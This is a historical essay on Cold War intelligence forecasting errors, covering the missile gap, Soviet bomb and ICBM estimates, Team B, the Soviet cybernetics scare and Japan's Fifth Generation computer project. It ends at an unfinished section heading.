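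Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, explained the failure to find the missiles by claiming that the Soviets were hiding them in barn silos and medieval monasteries. On that view, a search that found nothing was not evidence against the threat, just as it would not have ruled out the small uranium plant that Frisch and Peierls had imagined in Germany.

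Each service's estimate supported its case for funding. A large Soviet missile force would justify more bombers and missiles for the Air Force, while a small one would leave more money for the Army and Navy. This looks like threat inflation, which means presenting a rival as more dangerous than the evidence supports, but deliberate exaggeration is hard to distinguish from sincere belief. The Navy's lower figure may not have come from better judgment either. Kaplan reports that the head of the Navy's intelligence office had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, and that colleagues therefore distrusted his estimates.

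The table compares the estimates with the number of launchers that CIA analysts later worked out. The August 1960 estimate's figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the June 1961 figures come from Bird and Bird. A dash means the service gave no separate figure.

| Date of estimate | Target date | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual launchers |
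|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 500 | – | – | 4 to 38 |
| August 1958 | 1960 | 100 | – | – | 4 (mid-year) |
| August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 | – | – | 4 to 38 (mid-year) |
| February 1960 | Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | – | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
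| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | Current | 10–25 | About 50 | – | 4 (mid-1961) |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | 250 | – | 91 |

The agencies' February 1960 forecast of the Soviet ICBM force was too high by a factor of 35 to 50 for mid-1961, but by only four or five for mid-1963. The Soviet Union eventually built ICBMs in large numbers, but later than the agencies expected and of a different type.

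### Why one missile was a poor guide to many

American analysts called the missile that flew in August 1957 the SS-6. About 80% of those launched between mid-1957 and mid-1960 performed reliably in flight, and the SS-6 became the main launcher for the Soviet space programme. But it made a poor weapon. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) described it as twice as bulky as Atlas. The Soviets could probably move it long distances only by rail. Its fuel would not keep inside the missile, so each one needed storage for at least five large railway tank cars' worth of propellant. Crews also had to assemble and check it at a permanent site with heavy lifting equipment. The first two big launch areas at Tyuratam had each taken about two years to build.

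The agencies knew most of this. They still calculated that one large factory could make 10 to 15 of the missiles a month and, without major interruptions, would have made 200 to 300 by mid-1961. The arithmetic was reasonable, but it showed only how many missiles the Soviets could have made if they had wanted to.

By September 1961 the agencies believed that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few SS-6s and to develop a smaller replacement. This decision was hard to see from outside because the Soviets kept launching SS-6s, and analysts took the continued tests as a sign that deployment was coming. When the Soviets began preparing sites for the newer missiles, many analysts mistook those for SS-6 sites.

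Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was deploying large numbers of missiles that could reach Europe but not the United States. By September 1961 the agencies estimated that it had 250 to 300 launchers for them. Khrushchev's talk of mass production was therefore much closer to the truth for these missiles than for ICBMs. The difference was already visible in the pace of testing. In August 1958 the agencies reported that the Soviets had tested a 700-mile missile about twice a month since 1955, but only four to six ICBMs in the previous year.

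### The British estimates

British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans, in some cases probably identical material, but produced more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs. A shortage of information therefore cannot fully explain the American mistake. Analysts in the two countries started from different assumptions, and both groups were slow to change their minds.

For most of the period, however, the British did a relatively poor job of estimating medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which were the ones that threatened Britain. Soviet leaders exploited British fears during the Suez crisis of November 1956, when the premier, Nikolai Bulganin, hinted at a missile attack on Britain, although the missile the Soviets were then deploying could not reach it. The NSA analyst later heard from a Royal Air Force officer that Britain had recalled two of its four squadrons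 from Cyprus and Crete because of the threat. This second-hand recollection suggests that the British could also take a threat as evidence of a capability the Soviets did not have.

### Aircraft, satellites and a spy

American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. They photographed the missile test ranges well but covered few of the places where the Soviets might have deployed ICBMs. Diplomatic concerns also limited the flights, and President Eisenhower stopped them for 16 months at the height of the controversy. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. His route would have taken him over suspected ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya in northern Russia, and CIA historians think his photographs would have identified launch facilities at both.

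Corona, a secret photographic satellite programme, succeeded for the first time that August, on its fourteenth attempt. That mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were less sharp, but they covered far more ground. They helped analysts show that something was not there, which individual flights could not do.

Partial satellite coverage could rule out a large missile force long before it could rule out a small one. Suppose the Soviet Union had 200 launchers in 25 complexes of eight, scattered at random, and that good photographs covered half of the likely area. The chance of missing all 25 complexes would be one in 2 to the power of 25, or about one in 33 million. With only three complexes, the chance would be one in eight. A force hidden in places the satellites had not covered would be harder to exclude, but hundreds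 of launchers would have been hard to hide. CIA analysts had estimated from American experience that a 500-missile programme might need up to 500,000 construction workers.

In April 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, met CIA and British officers and told them that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge ICBM programme when hardly any missiles existed, but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many. One informant could have been mistaken or lying, and the agencies waited for more evidence. In June they lowered their estimate for that summer to between 50 and 100. Analysts then used new satellite photographs from June and July to identify two ICBM complexes and rule out many other suspected sites.

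On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate again, to between 10 and 25 launchers. The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) judged that the first Soviet missile had probably been "too cumbersome" for large-scale deployment. The Air Force still thought there were about 50 launchers. The agencies' forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 proved correct.

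The well-known figure of four ICBMs at Plesetsk comes from later analysis. In September 1961 the agencies thought the Soviets might be able to fire only a few missiles, from Tyuratam and one operational complex, "perhaps Plesetsk". Analysts did not firmly identify Plesetsk as an SS-6 base until a satellite photographed it in 1962. The Arms Control Association counts only two deployed missiles at the end of 1960. By either count, the United States had at least as many deployed ICBMs as the Soviet Union throughout the supposed gap.

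### What the mistake changed in the United States

After the Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. It also spent more on science education and student aid. But it is hard to say how much of this came from the inflated estimates, because an accurate estimate would still have included a working Soviet ICBM, and Sputnik would have been just as visible.

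Fear of a missile gap could help American missile programmes win money or grow, but it did not create all of them. Atlas became operational in September 1959, less than two years after Sputnik, so it cannot have begun as a response to the gap. The Navy's Polaris submarines and the Air Force's Minuteman ICBMs were due to follow by about 1963.

Eisenhower resisted some of the pressure because he remembered the bomber gap. In 1958 he had an aide find out why the predicted Soviet bombers had not appeared, and the aide reported that the forecasts had rested on false assumptions about factories. But Eisenhower would not tell Congress about the U-2 flights, so his critics could not see why he was calm. In October 1960 John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate for president, said that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. The NSA analyst thought Kennedy was only repeating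 the agencies' own estimates. Thielmann is more critical, pointing out that Kennedy misdescribed the trend and citing research finding that he preferred the Air Force's numbers to what officials told him in hearings.

Experts outside government had the same problem. The RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the Air Force, received its estimates from the Air Force after 1958 and did not know how far the other services disagreed. Its analysts tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles as well as 500. They thought they were allowing for a wide range of error, but the Army and Navy expected only 50 in mid-1961 and the true number was four.

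RAND's main argument, made by its strategist Albert Wohlstetter, was that deterrence depended on how much of the American force would survive a surprise attack, not on whether the Soviets had more missiles. A country with many vulnerable bombers might be in danger from a smaller number of missiles. This was a sound way to think about deterrence, and it gave the United States a reason to protect its forces even if there was no gap. But the danger seemed urgent only because the estimated Soviet missile force was large enough to hit dozens of bases.

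The same argument helps explain why the American build-up continued after September 1961. The agencies had reduced their count of existing missiles, but they still believed Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers. They thought the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. Missile programmes take years, so American planners were preparing for the force they expected later in the decade. They had some reason to do so, since the Soviet force grew from four launchers to 91 in two years, and later American estimates of its size were sometimes too low.

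The prospect of American superiority also attracted some officers. The American Prospect (1994) published notes of a National Security Council meeting on 20 July 1961, two months before the agencies abandoned the idea of a missile gap. At the meeting, military and intelligence leaders presented President Kennedy with plans for a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. Some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently believed that by late 1963 the United States might have enough of a lead in missiles for a successful first strike. Gresham, writing for a popular history site, reports that the commander of Strategic Air Command pressed for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times the number the United States eventually built.

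### Whether haste caused accidents

There is little evidence that the missile gap led American engineers to cut corners on safety. Bird and Bird's collection describes launch failures and hurried work on several missiles at once, but it does not connect any American accident with the mistaken estimates. Failures were common in early rocketry, so establishing a connection would require evidence that a particular team skipped a test or ignored a warning because it thought the Soviets were ahead.

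The worst accident of these years was in the Soviet Union, where a new ICBM exploded at Tyuratam in October 1960 during preparations for its first flight. The explosion killed or injured hundreds of people. Among the dead was Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, whose death Moscow Radio blamed on an air crash. CIA analysts concluded that the missile had malfunctioned. Even if haste contributed, the disaster would be evidence of the dangers of racing in general rather than of overestimating a rival, because the Soviet Union really was behind the United States.

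Fear of a Soviet missile attack led the Air Force to accept other risks. It spread its bombers over more bases and kept some of them in the air, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Kaplan notes that the Air Force also liked these measures because pilots loved to fly and the bombers would wear out sooner and need replacing. Bombers on airborne alert later crashed with hydrogen bombs on board, near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. The missile-gap estimates had helped justify such flights, but the Air Force continued them for years after the gap had disappeared.

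## Soviet strength underestimated, and the overcorrection, 1949–1976

American intelligence sometimes underestimated Soviet power. The CIA expected the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came, and in the 1960s the agencies repeatedly predicted fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union deployed. Those low forecasts came soon after the exaggerated missile gap, and a new round of overestimates followed in the 1970s. Embarrassment about one error may have led analysts to overcorrect into the opposite one.

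### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, a CIA report had repeated the agency's forecast that the most probable date was mid-1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the forecast became less accurate over time. In October 1946, analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953, but over the next two years they moved towards the later date. Their July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950, almost a year after the actual test, as the earliest date that was even "remotely possible".

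Soviet secrecy left the analysts with few moves to judge, so they reasoned from what they thought the Soviet Union lacked. Prewar geological surveys suggested that it had little good uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the known ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. American officials also restricted exports of equipment that might help process such low-grade ore.

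But in December 1946 an engineer reported that a German chemical plant at Bitterfeld was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. A month later the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Steury writes that this much pure calcium could only have had a nuclear use, so the shipments were strong evidence of a large bomb programme.

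CIA analysts calculated that the calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 they recognised that the Soviets seemed to be building two large plutonium reactors, but they objected that the known uranium reserves could not support such a project. This led them to doubt the calcium evidence, when they could have taken it as a sign that the Soviets had more uranium than was known. The Soviets were already mining usable uranium in the Urals.

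The analysts also relied on the American timetable. They thought the Soviets had at most a small reactor like Fermi's of December 1942, and their worst case was that the Soviets would progress from there as fast as the Manhattan Project had. But Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work and could read the official American history of the project. They also had help from spies and German specialists.

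The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had searched German journals with Peierls. He worked at Los Alamos and gave Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb. Lobner writes that the first Soviet device may have been very similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The CIA had judged that the shortage of ore cancelled out any help from espionage, and in July 1950 it still did not believe the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the Manhattan Project.

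Historians credit espionage with saving the Soviet bomb program one to two years, according to *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a blog post by the company MiGFlug. If so, Soviet scientists would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951 without it, about two or three years before the date the CIA considered most probable. Because the design was copied, the test was weak evidence that they could have invented the bomb alone. But they had to produce the plutonium themselves, and the CIA had underestimated their ability to do so.

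The agency also gave the subject little attention. Its analysis office wrote roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. The United States discovered the test because an aircraft picked up radioactive debris. According to the National Security Archive, the monitoring network that made the discovery had been running routinely only since that spring. MiGFlug reports that natural events had caused the network's 111 previous alerts.

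After the surprise, the CIA overestimated the Soviet stockpile. In an August 1950 memorandum, it estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 bombs available. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, points out in a CIA history, *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, that the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. Embarrassment may have contributed to the error, but the Korean War, which began that June, had also made officials more fearful of Soviet intentions.

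### The missile build-up of the 1960s

While the agencies predicted hundreds of Soviet ICBMs that did not exist, they underestimated the forces that threatened Europe. In February 1960 they thought the Soviet Union wanted 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it eventually had 709. They had also expected its medium bomber force to level off at about 700 aircraft, but by 1960 it had more than twice as many.

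Garthoff attributes these errors to mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks the way one's own side does. American analysts regarded Europe as a secondary theatre for nuclear war and were puzzled that the Soviets, who had American and NATO nuclear forces close to their borders, put so much into it.

Similar assumptions affected ICBM forecasts. In the October 1964 NIE *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, the agencies wrote that they did not believe the Soviet Union "aims at matching the US in numbers of intercontinental delivery vehicles". They reasoned that the United States would detect such an effort and match or exceed it, and that the Soviet economy could not easily bear the cost. They predicted 400 to 700 operational ICBM launchers by mid-1970. The Air Force dissented and predicted 600 to 900, but the actual number was 1,371.

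The same thing happened year after year, as Garthoff's figures show:

| Date of estimate | Target date | Predicted ICBM launchers | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | Mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | Mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

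The final total would probably have been higher without SALT I, the 1972 arms-control agreement that limited the number of launchers. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* concludes that the agencies' underestimates in the 1960s were off by about as many launchers as their earlier overestimates. The percentage error in the 1960s was much smaller because the Soviet force had grown so large.

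The agencies made these mistakes because they misjudged what Soviet leaders would decide to build. Satellites showed them existing silos and those under construction, and their estimates for the next year or two were fairly accurate. Estimates beyond that had to include missiles that nobody had started to build, which satellites could not photograph.

Soviet leaders may not yet have made some of those decisions when the agencies issued their estimate on 8 October 1964. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power six days later. He had held down military spending by cutting conventional forces, while his successors expanded nuclear and conventional forces together. The change of leadership reasonably excuses part of the 1964 error, but it does not excuse the agencies for repeating the judgment over the next four years.

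Garthoff finds this persistence hard to understand. The United States also wanted missiles mainly for deterrence, and it had decided to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. American analysts could have inferred that Soviet leaders might want as many, to ensure that enough would survive an attack and to show that they were equals. The United States added 1,060 missiles and bombers to its strategic force from 1963 to 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 from 1968 to 1972.

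### Wohlstetter's comparison

In the early 1970s, many American scientists and officials believed that the United States habitually exaggerated Soviet forces and then built too many weapons in response. Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist who had warned in the 1950s that American bombers were vulnerable, tested the claim of exaggeration in the journal *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He restated and extended his analysis two years later.

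In *Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?*, Wohlstetter (1976) collected every long-term forecast of Soviet missile and bomber deployments he could find in the US defence secretary's annual reports to Congress from 1962 to 1972. He chose these reports because they were official, regular and specific enough to check, and because the secretaries used them to justify their budgets. He then compared each forecast with the number of weapons the Soviet Union had deployed by the target date.

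Each of the 51 forecasts had a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the real number, the midpoint exceeded it twice, and the high figure reached it only nine times.

Michael Nacht, one of his critics, replied that the forecasts had improved with time. Wohlstetter answered that Nacht had compared predicted totals with actual totals, which rewards forecasters for knowing what already exists. Suppose a rival adds 100 launchers every year, and a forecaster always predicts 10. At the start of the tenth year the rival has 900, so the forecaster predicts 910 and the rival ends up with 1,000. Measured by totals, the forecast looks 91% accurate:

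predicted total / actual total = 910 / 1,000 = 0.91

Measured by the change that the forecaster was trying to predict, it is no better than it was in the first year:

(910 − 900) / (1,000 − 900) = 10 / 100 = 0.10

When Wohlstetter made a similar correction for silos already finished or under construction, the ICBM forecasts averaged only about a third of the actual growth and got worse by about eight percentage points a year. He found the same tendency in the Air Force's forecasts, although they began well above the official ones. By 1964 even the highest of these long-range figures were too low, and in 1967 the Air Force accepted the official forecast.

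Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected that Wohlstetter was attacking a straw man, since no serious analyst thought the United States invariably overestimated Soviet forces. According to Wohlstetter, however, Stone himself had written that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat". George Kistiakowsky, once Eisenhower's science adviser, defended the older view in The New York Review of Books, writing that the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the worst-case estimate. That is hard to reconcile with Wohlstetter's count, in which the actual number exceeded the highest forecast 42 times out of 51.

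A more serious objection is that Wohlstetter counted the wrong things. In a letter in *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (Arms Control Association, 2019), Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather was one of Wohlstetter's main opponents, accuses Wohlstetter of cherry-picking. Warnke argues that American officials regularly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and Soviet progress in putting several warheads on each one. In the same exchange, Gregory Jones, who prepared many of Wohlstetter's figures, defends Wohlstetter's articles as an attempt to base policy on facts and notes that they did not call for more spending.

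Warnke is right that launchers were only part of the balance. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967 and began fitting its missiles with multiple warheads. In 1980 it still had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. Wohlstetter thought warhead counts were misleading too, because the largest offensive warhead was about a thousand times as powerful as the smallest. But the launcher forecasts were still too low, and Garthoff's review of the secret NIEs shows the same underestimates.

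The 51 forecasts are weaker evidence of a general habit than 51 independent forecasts would be. Many concerned the same Soviet build-up, and officials often described their latest figures as much like the previous year's. Wohlstetter's period also began in 1962, just after the missile gap. *Debate Over U.S. Strategy A Mixed Record* (Aspin, 1980) examined forecasts of eight major Soviet weapons developments, from the first atomic bomb to the more accurate missiles of the 1970s. Aspin, a Democratic congressman who chaired an intelligence oversight subcommittee, found overestimates, underestimates and at least two forecasts that were close to correct. He blamed few of the mistakes on poor intelligence gathering.

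### Team B

By the mid-1970s, members of a board that advised the president on intelligence thought the NIEs understated the Soviet threat. They proposed that outsiders with a more sceptical view of Soviet aims should see the same secret information as the official analysts, criticise the official estimate and write an alternative. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

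The outsiders became known as Team B. Two of its panels studied narrower technical questions, while the best-known one, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. The members and advisers of Pipes's panel included Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official; Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency; and Paul Wolfowitz, then a government arms-control official. The board wanted people who already doubted the official view, so the exercise was much better suited to finding underestimates than overestimates.

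Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union might expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. Many of its more specific claims later proved too high:

- It predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the real number was 235. It also considerably overestimated their range.
- It overestimated the accuracy of the two newest large Soviet ICBMs, the SS-18 and SS-19.
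- It expected a mobile defence against ballistic missiles, which the Soviet Union never deployed.
- It saw no sign that the civilian economy would limit Soviet strategic forces. Soviet leaders had in fact just slowed their military spending, and did not speed it up again for nine years.

The panel also worried that the Soviets might be developing a way to find submarines without sound. American intelligence had found no evidence of such a system, but the panel treated the lack of evidence as ominous. Strategic Air Command had reasoned similarly when it suggested that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barns.

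Pipes and other defenders argue that Team B was right about the larger question. They say official analysts wrongly assumed that Soviet planners shared American ideas about deterrence, when those planners were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. The record of the 1960s partly supports this, since the agencies had assumed that a few hundred missiles would satisfy Soviet leaders. In the official 1976 estimate, analysts also accepted that the Soviets wanted to be better placed than the United States if a nuclear war occurred. But that doesn't mean the Soviets expected to win, and Garthoff knows of no evidence that their leaders ever thought they could.

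Garthoff considers nearly all of the panel's criticisms wrong. He had worked on the earlier official estimates and on arms control, both of which Team B's supporters attacked. He was therefore not a neutral judge, but the numbers of bombers and missile defences do not depend on his opinion.

Concern about Soviet ICBMs went well beyond Team B. Many American officials feared a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles could destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some intelligence estimates projected as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Even in 1990, Soviet ICBMs, submarines and bombers together carried only about 10,700 warheads. Podvig concludes that the United States seriously overestimated the Soviet ICBM force and that the window never existed.

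### Whether each error caused the next

Some evidence suggests that the missile gap made officials wary of high estimates. In January 1964 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reminded Congress that earlier forecasts had "consistently overestimated Soviet ICBM strength". He then gave a forecast for 1967 whose midpoint turned out to be about 120 launchers too low. Wohlstetter thought the low estimates were very likely due in part to overcorrection, because the missile gap had publicly embarrassed the agencies.

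But the timing doesn't fit very well. Forecasts were still somewhat too high in 1961 and 1962, when the embarrassment was freshest, and the underestimates grew worse several years later as new silos appeared. McNamara's department did not mention the missile gap in its 1962 or 1963 reports. Wohlstetter suspected that McNamara brought the subject up again in 1964 to resist the military services' demands for money.

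In the late 1960s the agencies warned that the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for missile defence, far more than it ever built. General caution would have lowered that forecast too, so the analysts' assumptions about Soviet aims explain more of the pattern than general caution does. They had underestimated the forces facing Europe before anyone showed that the missile gap was false, and they kept their ICBM forecasts low because they thought Soviet leaders needed only a modest deterrent. Pauses in construction encouraged them because a pause could mean that the build-up was ending, though it could also mean that engineers were preparing a better missile.

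The link between the underestimates of the 1960s and the alarm of the 1970s is better supported. Garthoff, who had little sympathy for Team B, says the low forecasts increased concern about the growing Soviet force and affected later estimates. Graham publicly complained that the entire intelligence community had underestimated Soviet ICBMs for a decade. Team B also examined the agencies' record in detail. Passages of its report reprinted in *From the Archive* (2025) describe flaws that persisted even when different people drafted the estimates. Team B's review covered 1962 to 1975, so, like Wohlstetter's, it left out the missile gap.

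But the Soviet build-up would have worried Americans even if the agencies had predicted it correctly. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Some of the people behind Team B were also campaigning against arms-control talks and détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. They would probably have attacked the estimates anyway, but a decade of low forecasts gave them a much stronger case.

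## Soviet cybernetics and Japan's Fifth Generation computers

American analysts could eventually count Soviet missile silos in photographs, but they had no comparable way to measure progress in computing. Much of what they knew about foreign programmes came from books, speeches and published plans. In the early 1960s, some American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon use computers to run its whole economy. Twenty years later, many people in the United States and Europe feared that Japan would take the lead in artificial intelligence.

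### The Soviet plan to automate the economy

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched the field with a book in 1948. One of its central ideas is feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and adjusts, as a thermostat does when a room gets too warm. Soviet journalists and philosophers attacked cybernetics as a capitalist pseudo-science in the early 1950s, while the Soviet military was secretly building computers. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), by the historian Slava Gerovitch, describes how scientists from military computing made the subject respectable after Stalin's death.

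In October 1961 the Communist Party adopted a programme that named cybernetics among the sciences needed to build communism. The Soviet Academy of Sciences published a book for the occasion, *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. Soviet enthusiasts wanted to build regional computer centres that would collect economic data and help planners decide what factories should make. A national network would then join the centres into a single system for managing the economy.

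These scientists were trying to win over their own government. Gerovitch explains in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) that many officials doubted the plan and that computerised decisions threatened the power of the ministries. Colonel Anatoly Kitov made a related proposal for military computer centres to work on economic problems in peacetime, but according to Gerovitch, the armed forces did not want to mix military and civilian work. This resistance was harder for American readers to see than the scientists' enthusiasm. One American reviewer of the 1961 book suggested that cybernetics might be among the weapons Khrushchev had in mind when he threatened to "bury" the West.

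### The warning to the Kennedy administration

The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. Its analysts warned that automation might raise Soviet productivity enough to disrupt world markets. On 15 October 1962 John J. Ford, who led the work, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. News of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted the briefing. Two days later Ford sent a written summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a special assistant to President Kennedy. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on the subject.

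Schlesinger passed the warning to Robert Kennedy on 20 October 1962, five years after Sputnik and during the Cuban missile crisis. He wrote that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviets a tremendous advantage. He thought that by 1970 they might have whole groups of factories controlled by self-teaching computers. He concluded that "we are finished" if the United States went on neglecting cybernetics.

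Within two weeks, on 1 November, the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote to one of the president's advisers that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than what American companies were already doing. He added that the Soviets were collecting a great deal of economic data, but that nobody had worked out how to make good use of it.

President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to have experts compare the two countries' work. Arrow joined the panel, which met several times in 1963. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer who also took part, later recalled that the members had dismissed a thick CIA report as "a fairy story". Wiesner thought the idea of a cybernetics gap was ridiculous. When he visited the Soviet Union in 1964, he could find only one modern automated production plant, which bottled champagne.

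The panel stopped work after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation, but the CIA continued to warn about the Soviet programme. In February 1964 it sent a secret report to about a hundred people across the government. Its analysts relied heavily on what Soviet scientists published. That July, the CIA (1964) produced a 67-page report on Soviet AI research, also based mainly on open Soviet literature.

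Some CIA reports were more careful than Gerovitch's quotations suggest, although he says the agency's analysts "wildly overestimated" the threat. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) said that the Soviets were still at an early stage of developing a national network, and that Soviet industry was bad at producing computers even though Soviet scientists knew how to design them. But it also described a marked acceleration in Soviet efforts and counted 350 computer centres that might one day join the network, up from 240 a year earlier. A footnote explained that the Soviets might have built the extra 110 centres that year, or the CIA might only have found them then. The increase was therefore poor evidence of how fast the Soviet programme was growing.

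### What the Soviet Union had

The word "centre" was also misleading, because most of these places had only one computer and no network linked them. In 1964 the CIA reported that architects were drawing up plans for the headquarters of the automated economy, on a site already chosen in Moscow. The institute responsible for designing the system was working in a few rooms without a computer. It received its first one, a slow and unreliable Ural-14B, in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. The institute's new building was not finished until the mid-1970s.

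The Soviet Union could design a good computer, but as with its first ICBM, one advanced machine was a poor guide to how many the country could produce and use. In 1965, CIA analysts called the BESM-6 the country's outstanding achievement in technical cybernetics and correctly expected that it would take years to become widely available. Soviet factories built only about 350 over the next 20 years, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). A census in January 1970 found 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union and 62,500 in the United States.

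On 1 October 1970 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov asked the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, to pay for a national computer network. He wanted it to make central planning faster and possibly to handle electronic money, according to CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank. The New East Digital Archive puts the cost at 20 billion roubles. The Politburo never paid for the full network. Each ministry built its own system, usually incompatible with the others, and kept control of its own data.

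The Americans who raised the alarm were partly right about Soviet intentions, since the party had endorsed cybernetics and the government launched a huge effort to computerise management in the 1970s. But they wrongly assumed that a centralised state could easily carry out a plan its leaders had approved. The ministries that would have lost power were able to stop it.

### Whether the scare paid for American AI research

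American AI research received much more money from 1963, but there is little evidence that fear of Soviet cybernetics was the reason. Most of the money came from the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), part of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). The office's first head, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, funded Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with an initial grant of about $2 million. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher there, recalled having so much money that for years he never had to choose between projects.

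Licklider knew Wiesner and two members of the panel well, and Gerovitch suggests that the scare drew officials' attention to work on people and computers. But Licklider had published his main ideas in 1960, and ARPA created his office in 1962, before the panel existed. He argued for the research by saying that military commanders needed interactive computers. Simon joked that his panel had been "too honest", since reporting that the Soviet threat was real would have secured AI funding for years.

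The scare may even have hurt some American researchers. It linked cybernetics with communism, and Heinz von Foerster, a leading cyberneticist, remembered American funders neglecting the field afterwards.

### What Japan promised

In October 1981 Japanese officials and scientists presented a plan for "fifth generation" computers at an international conference in Tokyo. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then chips with very large numbers of components. Japan's trade ministry launched the ten-year project in April 1982 and created a research institute for it, ICOT, led by the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi.

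The researchers wanted to build computers for logical inference. Suppose a program contains two facts, that Aiko is Ben's mother and that Ben is Chie's father, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The computer can infer that Aiko is Chie's grandparent. A medical or engineering program might need to chain thousands of such steps and try many rules that turn out not to help.

Most computers of the time carried out one instruction after another. ICOT planned a parallel machine with about 1,000 processors, which could explore different possibilities at once. But one processor often needs a result from another, so adding processors does not increase speed in proportion. ICOT aimed for 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second, at least a thousand times the speed of existing machines. The planners also hoped such computers would understand speech, translate between languages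 and draw on large stores of knowledge.

Foreign observers often read even more into the plan. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, Fuchi later recalled that the project's early public image was sensational, with reports abroad describing a ten-year effort to build machines that could reason almost like people. The name encouraged this by suggesting that Japan was about to make all existing computers obsolete. Observers could also easily confuse the project with a separate Japanese programme, begun in January 1982, to build a supercomputer for ordinary numerical calculations. That machine was supposed to perform 10 billion calculations per second, but it had little to do with reasoning.

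### The alarm in the United States

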